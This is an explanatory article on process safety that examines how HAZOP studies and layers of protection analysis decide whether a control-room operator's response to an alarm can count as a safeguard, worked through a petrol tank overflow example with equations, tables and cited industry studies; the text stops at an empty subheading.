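# Counting on the operator: how HAZOP and layers of protection analysis treat human intervention as a safeguard

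## Hazard analysis, protection layers and the role of the operator

Process safety is the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants handling dangerous materials. Much of the work is done before anything goes wrong. A team works out how an accident could start, lists the safeguards that might stop it, and judges whether they are enough. Often one of those safeguards is a control room operator, who is expected to notice a rising level or hear an alarm and close a valve. Two standard methods help the team judge how much protection the operator provides. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a team review that looks for ways in which a process can depart from its design. Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) is a rough calculation of how often the resulting accident would happen, given all the safeguards against it.

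### A petrol tank that can overflow

A pipeline from a distant refinery fills a petrol tank at a fuel depot. The tank is 20 metres high, holds 10,000 cubic metres and receives up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so at full flow the level rises four centimetres a minute. If nothing stops the transfer, petrol spills over the rim, some of it turns to vapour, and a spark can ignite the cloud. The dimensions are those of a real tank that the Process Safety Leadership Group (2009) used as a worked example in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. The Group, a joint body of British regulators and industry, wrote the guidance in response to the 2005 overflow and explosion at the Buncefield depot.

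During a routine transfer, an operator watches a level gauge on a screen and stops the flow when the petrol reaches the planned height. The gauge, screen, valve and operator together form the basic process control system (BPCS), meaning the equipment and arrangements that run the plant normally, as distinct from those that protect it. The Group's definition includes the people who normally control the level as well as the equipment, so a person can be part of the system whose failure starts the accident.

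Now suppose the gauge sticks at 15 metres while the petrol keeps rising. The stuck gauge is an initiating event, which is an equipment failure, human error or outside event that starts an accident sequence. Engineers give each initiating event a frequency per year. The same overflow could also start because an operator routes the petrol to the wrong tank, or because the refinery fails to stop pumping when the depot asks.

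Suppose the tank also has two more level sensors, both separate from the gauge. One sounds an alarm at 19.72 metres, and the operator has to respond. The other closes a valve automatically at 19.92 metres. At full flow, petrol reaches the rim seven minutes after the alarm. The worked example allots the first five minutes to the operator and the last two to the automatic trip.

The trip is a safety instrumented function, an instrumented action whose purpose is protection. Engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. The inverse of the PFD is the risk reduction factor, so a trip that fails once in a hundred demands makes the accident a hundred times rarer. Engineers group these functions by PFD into safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers PFDs from 0.01 to 0.1, SIL 2 from 0.001 to 0.01, and SIL 3 from 0.0001 to 0.001.

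Other safeguards at the depot include operator training, walks round the site and a bund, which is a wall around the tank that catches spilled liquid. A HAZOP team can list anything that helps against a hazard as a safeguard, whether or not it is reliable. To count as an independent protection layer (IPL), a safeguard must be able to stop the sequence alone, must not depend on the initiating event or the other layers, and must be auditable. The bund may keep petrol out of the groundwater, but it does not prevent a vapour cloud, so it gets no credit as an IPL against the explosion.

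The high-level alarm also falls short as a protection layer if it consists only of a sensor and a hooter. The Process Safety Leadership Group requires any layer to include means of detecting the hazard, working out what to do, and doing it in time. The sensor and hooter provide only detection, so the operator and a working valve have to supply the rest.

### HAZOP

A HAZOP team usually has three to eight members, and Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, wants operators and maintenance staff among them. The team divides the plant into nodes, mostly single pipes and vessels, and states what each one is intended to do. It then combines a guide word with some aspect of that intended function. The standard guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". "No" with "flow" gives no flow, and "more" with "level" gives an overfull tank. For each deviation,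 the team brainstorms causes, traces each cause to its consequences, lists the existing safeguards, and recommends new ones where those seem inadequate.

The guide words help people think of things they would otherwise skip. "As well as flow" is useful only when somebody asks what else could be happening in the pipe and realises that the liquid might be reacting with itself and blocking the line.

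HAZOP came out of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the British chemical company. In the early 1960s, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), three people there met three days a week for four months to go through the design of a new phenol plant. They worked from "critical examination", a technique ICI already used to question management decisions. It is less clear who deserves the credit. Some people have named Trevor Kletz, ICI's safety adviser, as the inventor, but according to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz* (2012), he credits a production manager, Ken Gee. Crawley, in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018), traces the method's beginnings to the phenol plant in 1964 but regards Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell as the real instigators. They led a test run of the full method on a boiler plant in 1968.

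HAZOP stayed largely inside ICI until 1974, when the Institution of Chemical Engineers began offering courses with ICI tutors. An explosion had just destroyed the chemical works at Flixborough, in England, and the first course filled up. The Chemical Industries Association published a guide in 1977.

### From the HAZOP record to LOPA

LOPA is a generation younger than HAZOP. It began partly as a response to some early company and industry standards in the 1990s that would have imposed a minimum SIL for a given severity of accident, with little regard for the plant's other protections. Engineers wanted a way to show that those other layers already provided enough protection. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) give an insider account of this history in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*. Several companies developed their own versions and compared them at a 1997 conference of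 the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The CCPS published the first textbook in 2001, with Dowell and Bridges as principal authors. Bridges, Dowell and Massello now estimate that engineers have carried out several million LOPAs. That is more than they wanted, since they had expected the method to be needed for only a few per cent of the scenarios that HAZOP teams find.

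A LOPA analyst starts from what the HAZOP team wrote down. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a draft annex to IEC 61511, the international standard for instrumented protection in the process industries, which pairs the two records item by item. For the petrol tank the pairs look like this, with an invented frequency for the gauge:

| HAZOP record | Use in LOPA | Petrol tank |
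|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Impact event | Overflow, vapour cloud, explosion |
| Severity of the consequence | Severity level | Several deaths possible |
| Cause | Initiating event | Level gauge sticks |
| Frequency of the cause | Initiating frequency | 0.1 per year |
| Existing safeguards | Possible protection layers | Alarm with operator response, trip, bund |
| Recommended safeguards | Further risk reduction | A more reliable trip |

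Most of these entries carry over with little change, except the safeguards. The HAZOP team may have listed anything that helps, so the analyst has to strike out whatever fails the tests for an IPL. In this case the analyst strikes out the bund, and would also strike out the alarm if it took its signal from the stuck gauge.

### The LOPA equation

What survives goes into a multiplication. The accident frequency $f$ equals the initiating frequency $f_I$ times the PFD of every layer:

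$$f = f_I \times PFD_1 \times PFD_2 \times \dots \times PFD_n$$

Suppose the gauge sticks once in ten years, so $f_I$ is 0.1 per year, and the operator's response to the alarm has a PFD of 0.1. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats that PFD as typical in a well-designed system. Without the trip, the tank would overflow 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year. If the company will tolerate only 0.0001 overflows a year, the trip needs a PFD below 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01, which puts it in SIL 2. In practice, companies mainly use LOPA in this way, to work out how good an instrumented function they have to buy.

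The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If a single fault can disable both the alarm and the trip, the tank will overflow more often than calculated, perhaps much more often.

The Process Safety Leadership Group uses a fuller version, which adds up the results for all $K$ initiating events and brings in two further kinds of probability:

$$f^C = \sum_{i=1}^{K} f_i^I \times \prod_m P_{im}^{EE} \times \prod_j PFD_{ij} \times \prod_k P_{ik}^{CM}$$

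The terms marked $EE$ are enabling conditions, such as the chance that a transfer is under way when the gauge fails. Those marked $CM$ are conditional modifiers, such as the chance that the cloud ignites or that somebody is standing in it. Both are reasonable in principle, but they give an analyst more ways to understate the risk. Bridges and colleagues have often seen analysts "cook" a result with modifiers that did not apply, and would rather leave modifiers out altogether. They also warn that if an operator responds to an alarm by walking over to look, the probability that a person is in the danger zone is 1.

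### Where people enter the sequence

The operator at the depot can start an accident by overestimating the free space in the tank, opening the wrong valve, or missing the moment to stop. These errors belong in the initiating frequency, which the Process Safety Leadership Group calculates by multiplying the number of times a year that somebody does the task by the human error probability (HEP), the chance of failing at it on one occasion. If the depot fills the tank every week and the operator makes the error once in a hundred fills, the frequency is 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 per year. That is one demand on the protection layers about every two years, five times as often as the sticking gauge causes one.

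People also stop accidents, and the equation then includes the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of their response. When the operator hears the independent alarm and closes the valve, the alarm, the operator and the valve make up a human response layer. HSE counts an operator who must act to perform a safety function as part of the safety-related system, and says the operator "will contribute significantly" to the system's chance of failure. On this view, a very reliable alarm cannot make up for an unreliable response, because the layer works only if every part of it works.

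All the other layers also depend on the people who maintain them. These people are easy to overlook because they have no separate line in the calculation, and their mistakes are included in the equipment's PFD. At the depot, a technician might bypass the trip to test it and forget to remove the bypass. The trip would then not work, but the LOPA would still list it with a PFD below 0.01.

A similar case is the pressure relief valve, which opens by itself when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Relief valves often have manual block valves in the same pipe, and a closed block valve makes the relief valve useless. Bridges and colleagues report that studies at several companies put the PFD of the relief valve itself between 0.001 and 0.02. The chance that somebody had left a block valve closed was about 0.01 to 0.04, even when it was tagged to stay open. Human error was therefore at least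 about as likely as mechanical failure, and often more likely. For this reason, the committee behind a later CCPS guideline set the PFD of the whole arrangement at 0.1, unless the site proved by independent audit that its staff did better, or fitted something more dependable than a tag.

People disagree about what counts as part of a protection layer. The committees that write standards for safety instrumented systems count only the instruments when they rate a function. Bridges and colleagues consider this an error, arguing that bypasses and miscalibrated sensors can lower a function from SIL 3 to SIL 1. They seem clearly right when the aim is to estimate how often a tank will overflow, since the petrol will spill whether the sensor broke or a technician left it switched off.

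### What "a human will sort it" claims

Suppose the HAZOP team reaches the stuck gauge, writes "operator will notice and stop the transfer" under safeguards, and moves on without recommending a trip. The team hasn't written down a PFD, but the entry implies one, which can be calculated from the equation.

By "will", the team presumably means that the operator is reliable enough. Taken literally, the word implies a PFD of zero, in which case the tank would never overflow and no other layer would be needed. The gauge sticks 0.1 times a year and the company tolerates 0.0001 overflows a year, so an operator who is the only layer must have a PFD of 0.001 or less. This means missing no more than one stuck gauge in a thousand, a performance at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. With the typical operator PFD of 0.1, the tank would overflow once a century on average, a hundred times more often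 than the company tolerates.

One could object that the depot's operators may be much better than typical. Perhaps they are, but the entry gives no grounds for thinking so, because it leaves out everything that would let anyone check:

- There is no alarm. With the gauge stuck at 15 metres the screen looks normal, and it is not obvious what the operator is going to notice.
- The action is vague. Stopping the transfer could mean closing a valve from the control room, sending someone out to close it by hand, or telephoning the refinery.
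- No time limit appears, although these actions take very different times and the tank allows only minutes.
- Nor is there any evidence that an operator has ever done this, in an emergency or in a drill.

Bridges and colleagues find that most companies recognise the need to test their instruments but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms, and they do not count a human action as an IPL until the company has validated and documented it. The Process Safety Leadership Group lists failings from HSE's review of early LOPA studies of tank overfilling, including overly optimistic human error probabilities and double counting of the benefit from human tasks.

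A better entry might read, "When the independent alarm sounds at 19.72 metres, the control-room operator closes the inlet valve from the console within five minutes; we drill this every quarter and keep the results." An analyst can test that claim and assign a number to it, but the number depends on what started the sequence. If the tank is overfilling because this same operator forgot to stop the transfer, the Group's simplest rule gives no credit for the alarm response, because it relies on the person who has just made the error.

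## Finding human error in a HAZOP study

An entry such as "operator will notice and stop the transfer" gets into a hazard analysis during the HAZOP meeting, in the few minutes the team spends on a single deviation. The meeting is also the best place to challenge the entry, because operators and engineers are there to answer questions. A LOPA analyst who reads the record afterwards can only guess what the team had in mind.

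### One deviation at the petrol tank

If the node is the petrol tank with its inlet pipe and valve, the team might state the design intent as taking in petrol at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour and stopping when the level reaches 19 metres. The guide word "more" applied to "level" then means any level above 19 metres.

Next the team looks for causes. The gauge may stick, the operator may overestimate the free space and accept too large a delivery, or the refinery may keep pumping after the depot has asked it to stop. The team traces each cause to its consequence as if nobody intervened and the alarm and trip both failed. Otherwise a good safeguard would make the hazard look harmless, and it might drop out of the record. A hurried team might write this:

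| Cause of high level | Consequence | Safeguards | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge sticks at 15 metres | Overflow, vapour cloud, possible explosion with several deaths | Operator intervenes; high-level alarm; automatic trip; bund | None |
| Operator overestimates the free space | As above | As above | None |
| Refinery keeps pumping | As above | As above | None |

With four safeguards against each cause, it is easy to see why the team recommended nothing. But "operator intervenes" and "high-level alarm" are probably the same safeguard written down twice, since the alarm does nothing until the operator acts on it. And the operator's intervention means something different for each cause, as four questions bring out:

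| Question | Gauge sticks | Operator overestimates the space | Refinery keeps pumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| What tells the operator? | The separate alarm at 19.72 metres | The gauge passing 19 metres, then the alarm | The gauge still rising after the call |
| Which action? | Close the inlet valve from the console | Close the inlet valve from the console | Close the inlet valve, since the call has failed |
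| How long until petrol reaches the rim? | 7 minutes from the alarm | 25 minutes from 19 metres | 25 minutes from 19 metres |
| Does the signal come from what failed? | The gauge's does, the alarm's does not | No, but the person reading it made the error | No |

If the gauge sticks, an alert operator might notice that the reading has stopped when it should be climbing, but the team should count only on the alarm. If the operator has misjudged the space, the instruments are working and there is plenty of time, so the doubt is whether the operator can be relied on.

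The team can now recommend that the depot write down and drill the response to the alarm, have a second person check the free space before each delivery, and make sure the operator can shut the inlet valve without waiting for the refinery.

### Two alarms on a storage sphere

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reproduces part of a real HAZOP table for twelve storage spheres, which are round vessels that hold liquid under pressure. The spheres supply pumps that feed a vaporiser. The deviation is low level, caused by an operator failing to switch away from a nearly empty sphere in time.

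The table marks the plant's level indication, which has a low-level alarm, as no IPL, with the reason "part of the cause". The operator decides when to switch by reading that same indication, so if the reading is wrong or the operator isn't attending to it, the alarm will probably not help either. The plant inspects the instrument every year, as government regulations require, which makes it more likely to work but doesn't make it independent of the cause.

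Another low-level alarm takes its signal from the safety instrumented system and leaves more than 60 minutes to switch spheres. The team labelled the response a human IPL, but added that it was only a possible one, if the operator acted quickly enough. To make it valid, the team recommended describing the response in a written troubleshooting guide and having every operator practise it once a year. Nobody proposed changing the alarm. The safeguard lacked any assurance that the operators would know what to do, and a yearly practice will show whether they are quick enough only if somebody times it.

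The same row lists two other safeguards, but neither is counted as an IPL. Nine other spheres might have enough liquid to switch to, and the plant always draws from two spheres at once, which are unlikely to run low together.

Another credit in the table is harder to accept. The team counted an operator who uses an ordinary control-system alarm to choose which sphere to fill as a safeguard against liquid flowing to the wrong place. If the same operator misdirected the flow, Bridges and colleagues' rule in the same paper would forbid the credit.

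### HAZOP of procedures

When a HAZOP team works from vessel to vessel, it finds an operator's error only if someone thinks of it while discussing a level, flow or pressure. The team can easily miss errors in rare tasks such as starting the plant, when the equipment is in an unusual state and people do much of the work by hand. In a HAZOP of a procedure, the team instead goes through the written steps of the task and asks how a person could get each one wrong.

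Bridges and Al-Zahrani (2019), in *Best Practices for Addressing Human Factors during PHAs/HAZOPs*, give a full set of guide words for this. (PHA, or process hazard analysis, is the general American term for studies like HAZOP.) The examples here apply them to a petrol delivery:

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The procedure lacks a necessary step | It never tells the operator to check that the trip is back in service after a test |
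| Skip | The person does not do the step | The operator does not check the free space |
| Part of | The person does only some of it | The operator closes one of two valves |
| More, less | Too much or too little, too fast or too slow | The operator sets too high a flow |
| Out of sequence | The person does it at the wrong point | The operator starts the flow and then checks the space |
| As well as | The person does something extra | The operator also opens the next tank's valve |
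| Other than, reverse | The person acts on the wrong thing, or the wrong way | The operator opens the wrong tank's valve |

A shorter version has only two guide phrases, "step not performed" and "step performed wrong". Bridges and Al-Zahrani reserve the full set for procedures where a mistake could be extremely serious, and use the short one for less dangerous tasks and an unstructured "what if?" discussion for simple ones. They don't analyse steps that begin with "check" or "verify", since these will be listed as safeguards against errors in other steps.

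Their worked example comes from a refinury unit that has lost its cooling water. In one step, the operators shut off the feed to two reactors. If the control room and the operator outside misunderstand each other, one reactor may go on receiving feed with no cooling, and the reaction can run away. The team also found that the procedure omitted a bypass valve, through which feed could continue after the main valve had closed. The procedure also had operators close the valves before stopping the pump, which could damage the pump's seal and start a fire. The operators usually stopped the pump first, so the team recommended correcting the document to match.

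In each case the team looked for a reason behind the error. An entry of "operator error" is inadequate because it suggests no remedy, whereas the plant can fix a confusing label or an ambiguous instruction. Bridges and Al-Zahrani want both a senior and a junior operator in the meeting, and they would rewrite any procedure that is less than 90% accurate before analysing it. Even their model table includes a weak safeguard against continued feed, which is that the field operator "may notice" the sound of liquid flowing through the valve.

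### Accidents during start-up, shutdown and maintenance

At BP's Texas City refinery, a distillation column overfilled during a start-up in 2005, and the released liquid exploded. According to Bridges and Al-Zahrani, an earlier HAZOP team had considered the column in continuous operation and judged that its highest level switch was not critical. The team reasoned that instruments on neighbouring units would show that something was wrong, and that the operator "would certainly notice" the level in a sight glass on rounds made twice a shift. Neither reason held during start-up, when swings on the neighbouring units were normal and operators routinely filled the column above both the range of its level transmitter and the switch. Bridges and Al-Zahrani think that a study of the start-up steps would probably have shown the switch to be critical. Their judgement is made with hindsight, but it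 is plausible because the team would have had to consider what happens when somebody overfills the column.

A study of an ethylene plant at Jubail in Saudi Arabia, owned by Al-Zahrani's company, gives a better idea of how much a node-by-node HAZOP leaves out. In January 2019 the team spent 14 days on normal operation and 5 on procedures. It made 115 safety-critical recommendations, and about 36% of them, 42 by the authors' count, came from the procedures. Many of these only corrected the order or wording of steps, but 14 called for new or better protection layers. In one case, control-room operators had to heat a reactor by one degree every five minutes by changing the settings manually, with no adequate safeguard if they heated it too fast. The team recommended adding an automatic safeguard.

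The usual argument for doing this everywhere is a statistic. Bridges and Bridges (2020), in *Abnormal Modes of Operation*, state that at least 70% of major process safety incidents have occurred during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and other abnormal operation. They attribute this to their consultancy, the Process Improvement Institute, and to the CCPS and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator. That sounds like three separate counts. But Bridges and Al-Zahrani, who set out the evidence in more detail, cite no count by OSHA or the CCPS. They cite these instead:

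- A 1989 journal article by B. Rasmussen, for a share of 60% to 75% of major accidents in continuous processes between 1970 and 1989.
- A list of 47 major accidents from 1987 to 2010, of which 69% happened in non-routine operation. They take it from Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, another paper from the consultancy.
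- A poll of more than 50 of the consultancy's clients, who put the share of their own moderate and major accidents at 70%.

Only Rasmussen's figure comes from outside the consultancy, and it is now decades old. The consultants compiled the list of 47 themselves, and their clients may not be typical of the industry. Still, the three figures are similar. They suggest that most major accidents at continuous plants, perhaps 60% to 75%, happened outside normal running, but the evidence is not strong enough to support "at least 70%".

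Bridges and Al-Zahrani go on to argue that a major accident is 30 to 50 times more likely during these operations than in normal running, because most continuous plants are shut down for 5% of the year or less. The arithmetic is right. If 70% of accidents fall in 5% of the time, the ratio of the two hourly rates is

$$\frac{0.70/0.05}{0.30/0.95} \approx 44$$

The 5% is the weak point because it covers only time when the plant is shut down, while the 70% also includes accidents during online maintenance, when the plant is running. If start-up, shutdown and maintenance together filled 15% of the year, the hourly accident rate during them would be about 13 times the rate during normal operation, which would still be a strong reason to study them.

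### What HAZOP teams miss

Even a thorough HAZOP does not estimate how often the operator will fail. The method is qualitative, so the record can list an alarm response beside an automatic trip without indicating that one may be ten times as reliable as the other. Some teams add a rough likelihood category, but the failure rates have to come from elsewhere.

The assumption of a steady state also limits HAZOP. Palmer and Chung, computer scientists at Loughborough University who worked on automating HAZOP, contrast continuous plants with batch plants, where material passes through distinct stages according to operating instructions. In a batch plant, a hazard can start with a departure from those instructions as well as with a change in temperature or pressure. Much the same is true of a continuous plant during startup. Brazier, in *Linking task analysis with other process safety activities*,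 reports from experience that HAZOP studies sometimes miss potential major accidents because the team concentrates on technical failures.

The team's own biases can also distort a study. *Human factors in the HAZOP process* (2024), from the Western Australian Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, lists several, and most of them would favour an entry like "operator intervenes". Optimism makes people underrate bad outcomes, and normality bias leads them to expect tomorrow to be like today. If a senior engineer says that the operators always catch the problem, others may defer to the engineer's authority or keep quiet to preserve harmony. Memory is also unreliable, and people judge vivid events to be more likely than dull ones, so a team might remember a dramatic rescue and forget the evenings when an alarm sounded for ten minutes before anyone looked.

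The Department suggests simple remedies for the team, which should bring written records of past incidents, invite dissent, and ask what evidence supports each prediction. The leader should be as impartial as possible and someone people feel able to speak up in front of. This advice is sensible, but it rests on general psychology, and the Department gives no measurements of how often HAZOP teams make these mistakes.

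Tiredness and haste make all of this worse. Feltoe (2013) describes how a project sets the length of a HAZOP early on, from a poor estimate that becomes "cast in stone". Engineers who have flown in from overseas may have flights home to catch, which adds to the pressure to finish. Feltoe advises studying the most important systems properly and leaving others out if necessary, rather than doing a quick "mini" HAZOP of everything. A team that is running late will be tempted to accept "operator intervenes" without asking the four questions, because each could start another half-hour of discussion.

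### Separate analysis of critical tasks

This makes it awkward to ask HAZOP teams to do still more. According to Bridges and Al-Zahrani, companies normally say they don't analyse start-up, shutdown and maintenance because it would take too long. They answer that a better-run study of normal operation would free the time. In their own cases the extra work was substantial but not overwhelming. After an explosion in 1989 killed 23 workers at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, a team spent three and a half weeks on normal operation of the first rebuilt unit and another two and a half on about 700 procedure steps, which added about 70% to the meeting time. The increase was about 36% at Jubail and about 25% at a Chinese petrochemical complex.

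The alternative is to keep the HAZOP roughly as it is and study the most important tasks separately, using safety-critical task analysis. Someone breaks a task into steps by reading the procedure, talking to operators and watching them work. A small team then considers how each step could fail and whether anyone could recover in time.

Ellis and Holt (2009), in *A Practical Application of 'Human-HAZOP' for Critical Procedures*, tried this at a chemical works in Manchester where operators pumped organic peroxide, which can burn or explode, out of 200-litre drums. Before pumping, they had to fill the space in each drum with nitrogen so that the vapour could not ignite. The site had fitted interlocks after a serious explosion, but an operator could still defeat the protection, for instance by not connecting the nitrogen hose to the drum.

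The method uses guide words much like those of a procedure HAZOP, but starts from one accident and covers only the steps that could cause or prevent it. Earlier attempts to review procedures at the site had spent too long on steps that had little to do with major accidents. For each credible error, the team asks whether somebody would detect it, work out what had gone wrong, and correct it before the accident happened.

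The most useful finding came before the team met, when Ellis and Holt watched a delivery while the usual day operator was away. The shift operator had been trained but left out several key safety steps. The supplier was changing from plastic to metal drums, and the operator was too intent on a new requirement to earth the metal ones to attend to the older precautions. This was one person on one day, so it is weak evidence of how often such lapses occur. But a HAZOP team working from drawings and the written procedure would probably have assumed that the operator followed it. The recommendations were mostly cheap, such as a sign listing the key steps, regular audits, and a marked place for the hose adaptor so that nobody would overlook it.

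Ellis and Holt also say that their method is not enough if the plant needs a lower human error probability than cautious data can support. Somebody then has to calculate the probability in detail instead of relying on the team's judgement.

HSE expects the most hazardous British sites to identify tasks in which people could start a major accident or fail to limit one. Henderson, in *Task identification for Human Factors Safety Critical Task Analysis*, reports that many sites have found this difficult, since a short list may leave out something important. Brazier also sees a risk of listing too many tasks, because one can argue that a very high proportion of tasks at a hazardous plant are critical. He suggests using the HAZOP record as a guide, by taking the deviations that could lead to a major accident and picking out every task that the team named as a cause or a safeguard. The task analysts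 can then tell the HAZOP team about anything it missed.

This method produces more than 30 tasks in Brazier's example of pressure in one part of a plant. He recommends formal task analysis for those with a clear beginning, end and series of steps, such as starting up the plant or replacing a relief valve. He advises against it for most responses to alarms and emergencies, because these depend on interpreting information and making decisions, which task analysis oversimplifies. For these he would instead examine the design of displays and alarms, and whether enough people are on duty. When an operator has to shut the plant down by hand, the steps are usually simple, and Brazier thinks the difficulty lies in the decision and in whether the operator is willing to stop production.

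## Deciding whether an operator's response counts as a protection layer

When a HAZOP team lists an operator's response as a safeguard, the LOPA analyst still has to decide whether to count it as a protection layer. The analyst includes the response in the multiplication if it passes every test, usually with a PFD of 0.1, and leaves it out if it fails any of them. Bridges and colleagues allow no partial credit, so a response with an estimated PFD worse than 0.1 is left out even if it would work more often than not.

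Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, expects an operator's response to meet the usual three conditions for an IPL. Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory, belonged to the group that assessed the LOPA studies of British fuel depots after Buncefield. Applied to a person, those conditions turn into seven narrower tests:

| Test | What the analyst looks for | An entry that fails |
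|---|---|---|
| Specific cue | A signal that points to this deviation | The operator "notices", while the stuck gauge looks normal |
| Complete chain | Detection, decision and action | A hooter, but no valve that the operator can reach |
| Independence | No person or equipment shared with the cause or another layer | The alarm takes its signal from the stuck gauge |
| Enough time | The response ends before it is too late | Somebody walks past the tank every four hours |
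| Written response | Instructions for this particular cue | "The operators know what to do" |
| Training | Practice for everyone who may be on duty | The relief operator has never done it |
| Records | Evidence that an auditor can check | Drills took place, but nobody kept the times |

### The cue and the action

Besides alarms, Bridges and colleagues accept a troublesome reading or a laboratory result as the operator's cue, provided the plant has set a limit at which the operator must act. An alarm doesn't automatically qualify. Kemble (2022), in *Final element failure alarms*, quotes IEC 62682, the international standard on alarm management, which defines an alarm as indicating a condition "requiring a timely response". A flashing light that calls for no particular response is therefore not an alarm in this sense.

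Chambers calls the rest of the chain "detect – think – do", and reports that companies often claim credit for detection alone. Analysts also tend to consider the operator but forget the equipment the operator uses. Bridges and colleagues ask whether the person is strong enough to close the valve by hand, how often the valve has failed, and whether the response still makes sense during start-up. The operator must also be out of danger before time runs out, which rules out an action that would leave somebody standing beside an overflowing tank.

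### Faults that need a new diagnosis

The operator's decision is the hardest part of the chain to assess. Bridges and colleagues accept a response to an unambiguous cue if the operator has a decision aid such as a written guide. They classify a response that requires "diagnosis of a novel fault situation" as beyond LOPA and give it no credit.

They don't argue for this exclusion at length, but it follows from the other tests. Nobody can write instructions for an unforeseen fault, train people to deal with it, or time them in a drill. Any estimate of the failure probability, or of the time needed to work out what was wrong, would be a guess.

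The exclusion leaves out much of what people are good at. Bridges and colleagues themselves recommend human responses partly because a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. Operators also sometimes work out strange faults in time to prevent an accident, but a company can't promise in advance that they will.

Some diagnosis is still acceptable. An operator can, for example, work through a list of already identified causes of low level. Good instructions can remove the need for diagnosis altogether. If the alarm at the petrol tank sounds at 19.72 metres while the gauge still reads 15, an operator without instructions has to work out which instrument is wrong. Instructions to close the inlet valve whenever the alarm sounds, whatever the gauge reads, make that unnecessary.

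### When the operator caused the problem

If an operator's error started the sequence, the analyst gives no credit for the same operator's attempt to correct it. Suppose the depot operator overestimates the free space in the tank and accepts too large a delivery. Even if the alarm and the inlet valve both work and there is plenty of time to respond, Bridges and colleagues would give the operator's response no credit, because whatever caused the mistake may persist when the alarm sounds. Their list of possible causes includes fatigue, illness, drugs or alcohol, distraction, overload, inexperience and faulty instructions.

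The rule against counting on operators to catch their own errors probably understates the protection in some cases, because people often correct their own slips, and a loud alarm can alert someone who has lost track of a delivery. But the LOPA equation has no term for a layer that depends partly on the cause, so the analyst can either treat the response as fully independent, which is too optimistic, or leave it out.

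The choice can make a large difference to the trip that the depot has to buy. With the earlier figures, the gauge sticks 0.1 times a year and the operator makes the error 0.52 times a year. If the analyst wrongly credits the alarm response against both causes, the demand on the trip is

$$(0.1 + 0.52) \times 0.1 = 0.062 \text{ per year}$$

To keep overflows below 0.0001 a year, the trip then needs a PFD below 0.0016, which puts it in SIL 2. If the analyst follows the rule, the alarm response counts only against the stuck gauge:

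$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.52 = 0.53 \text{ per year}$$

Now the trip needs a PFD below 0.00019, which is SIL 3. The depot might prefer to reduce the error rate or have somebody else respond to the alarm.

Adding a second operator doesn't guarantee independence. One operator's hangover won't impair the other, but faulty instructions or poor training could mislead everyone on the shift.

### Independence of the equipment

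The same test applies to the hardware. Bridges and colleagues count everything in the layer, including the small valves and tubes that connect a sensor to the vessel, and they let almost none of it serve another layer. If the analyst has already counted the BPCS as a protection layer, an alarm that sounds through the BPCS can't count as a second layer.

Chambers describes three situations in which HSE would refuse credit:

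- The operator acts through a valve or other final element that belongs to another protection layer.
- The operator relies on the BPCS's sensor and alarm display.
- The operator has other demands on their time.

At the depot, the analyst would have to check which valve the operator closes. If the trip closes the same valve, a single jammed valve defeats both layers, and the analyst can count only one.

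The rule against crediting anyone with "other demands" is harder to apply, since every control-room operator has other work. Taken literally, it would exclude almost every alarm response. A more workable rule would require the depot to show that someone will always be free to respond when this alarm sounds, including during meal breaks and large deliveries.

Independence is especially difficult to achieve at fuel depots because the same operators run the process and protect it. Chambers lists their tasks as calculating the free space, lining up the right tank, watching it fill, switching to the next one and stopping the flow. They also check the levels and respond to the alarms. Sites still relied on operators for both control and protection after Buncefield, but they added an electromechanical final layer.

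### The time test

The time test uses two intervals. The process safety time runs from the start of a deviation to the harmful event if nothing intervenes. The maximum allowable response time (MART) runs from the alarm point to the last moment at which the operator's action can still prevent the event. Engineers calculate both from the behaviour of the process, regardless of how fast they hope the operator will respond.

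Bridges and colleagues usually want the MART to be no more than half the process safety time. They also want it to exceed 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and 10 minutes if somebody has to go out into the plant. The response then qualifies if

$$t_{detection} + t_{decision} + t_{action} \leq MART$$

Take a process with a process safety time of 40 minutes and an alarm that leaves a MART of 20. The operator needs 2 minutes to detect the problem, 10 to decide what to do and 6 to do it. The total is 18 minutes, so the response passes with 2 minutes to spare. The same response fails if the alarm comes later or if there is no alarm and the operator has to discover the problem on a round:

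| Situation | Detection | Decision | Action | Total | MART | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm leaves 20 minutes | 2 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 20 | Pass |
| Alarm leaves 12 minutes | 2 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 12 | Fail |
| Operator makes a round every four hours | 240 | 10 | 6 | 256 | 20 | Fail |

If the alarm leaves the operator 12 minutes, assuming a quicker decision isn't enough to make the response count as a protection layer. Even with the decision cut to 5 minutes, the full response takes 13. The plant would also have to speed up the action, for instance by letting the operator close the valve remotely, or set the alarm to sound earlier.

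If an operator makes a round every four hours, the analyst has to allow the full four hours for detection, because the trouble is as likely to start just after a round as just before the next one. When detection depends on a laboratory sample, the detection time includes the wait for the next sample, the trip to the laboratory, the analysis, and the time taken to report the result.

#### Where the decision times come from

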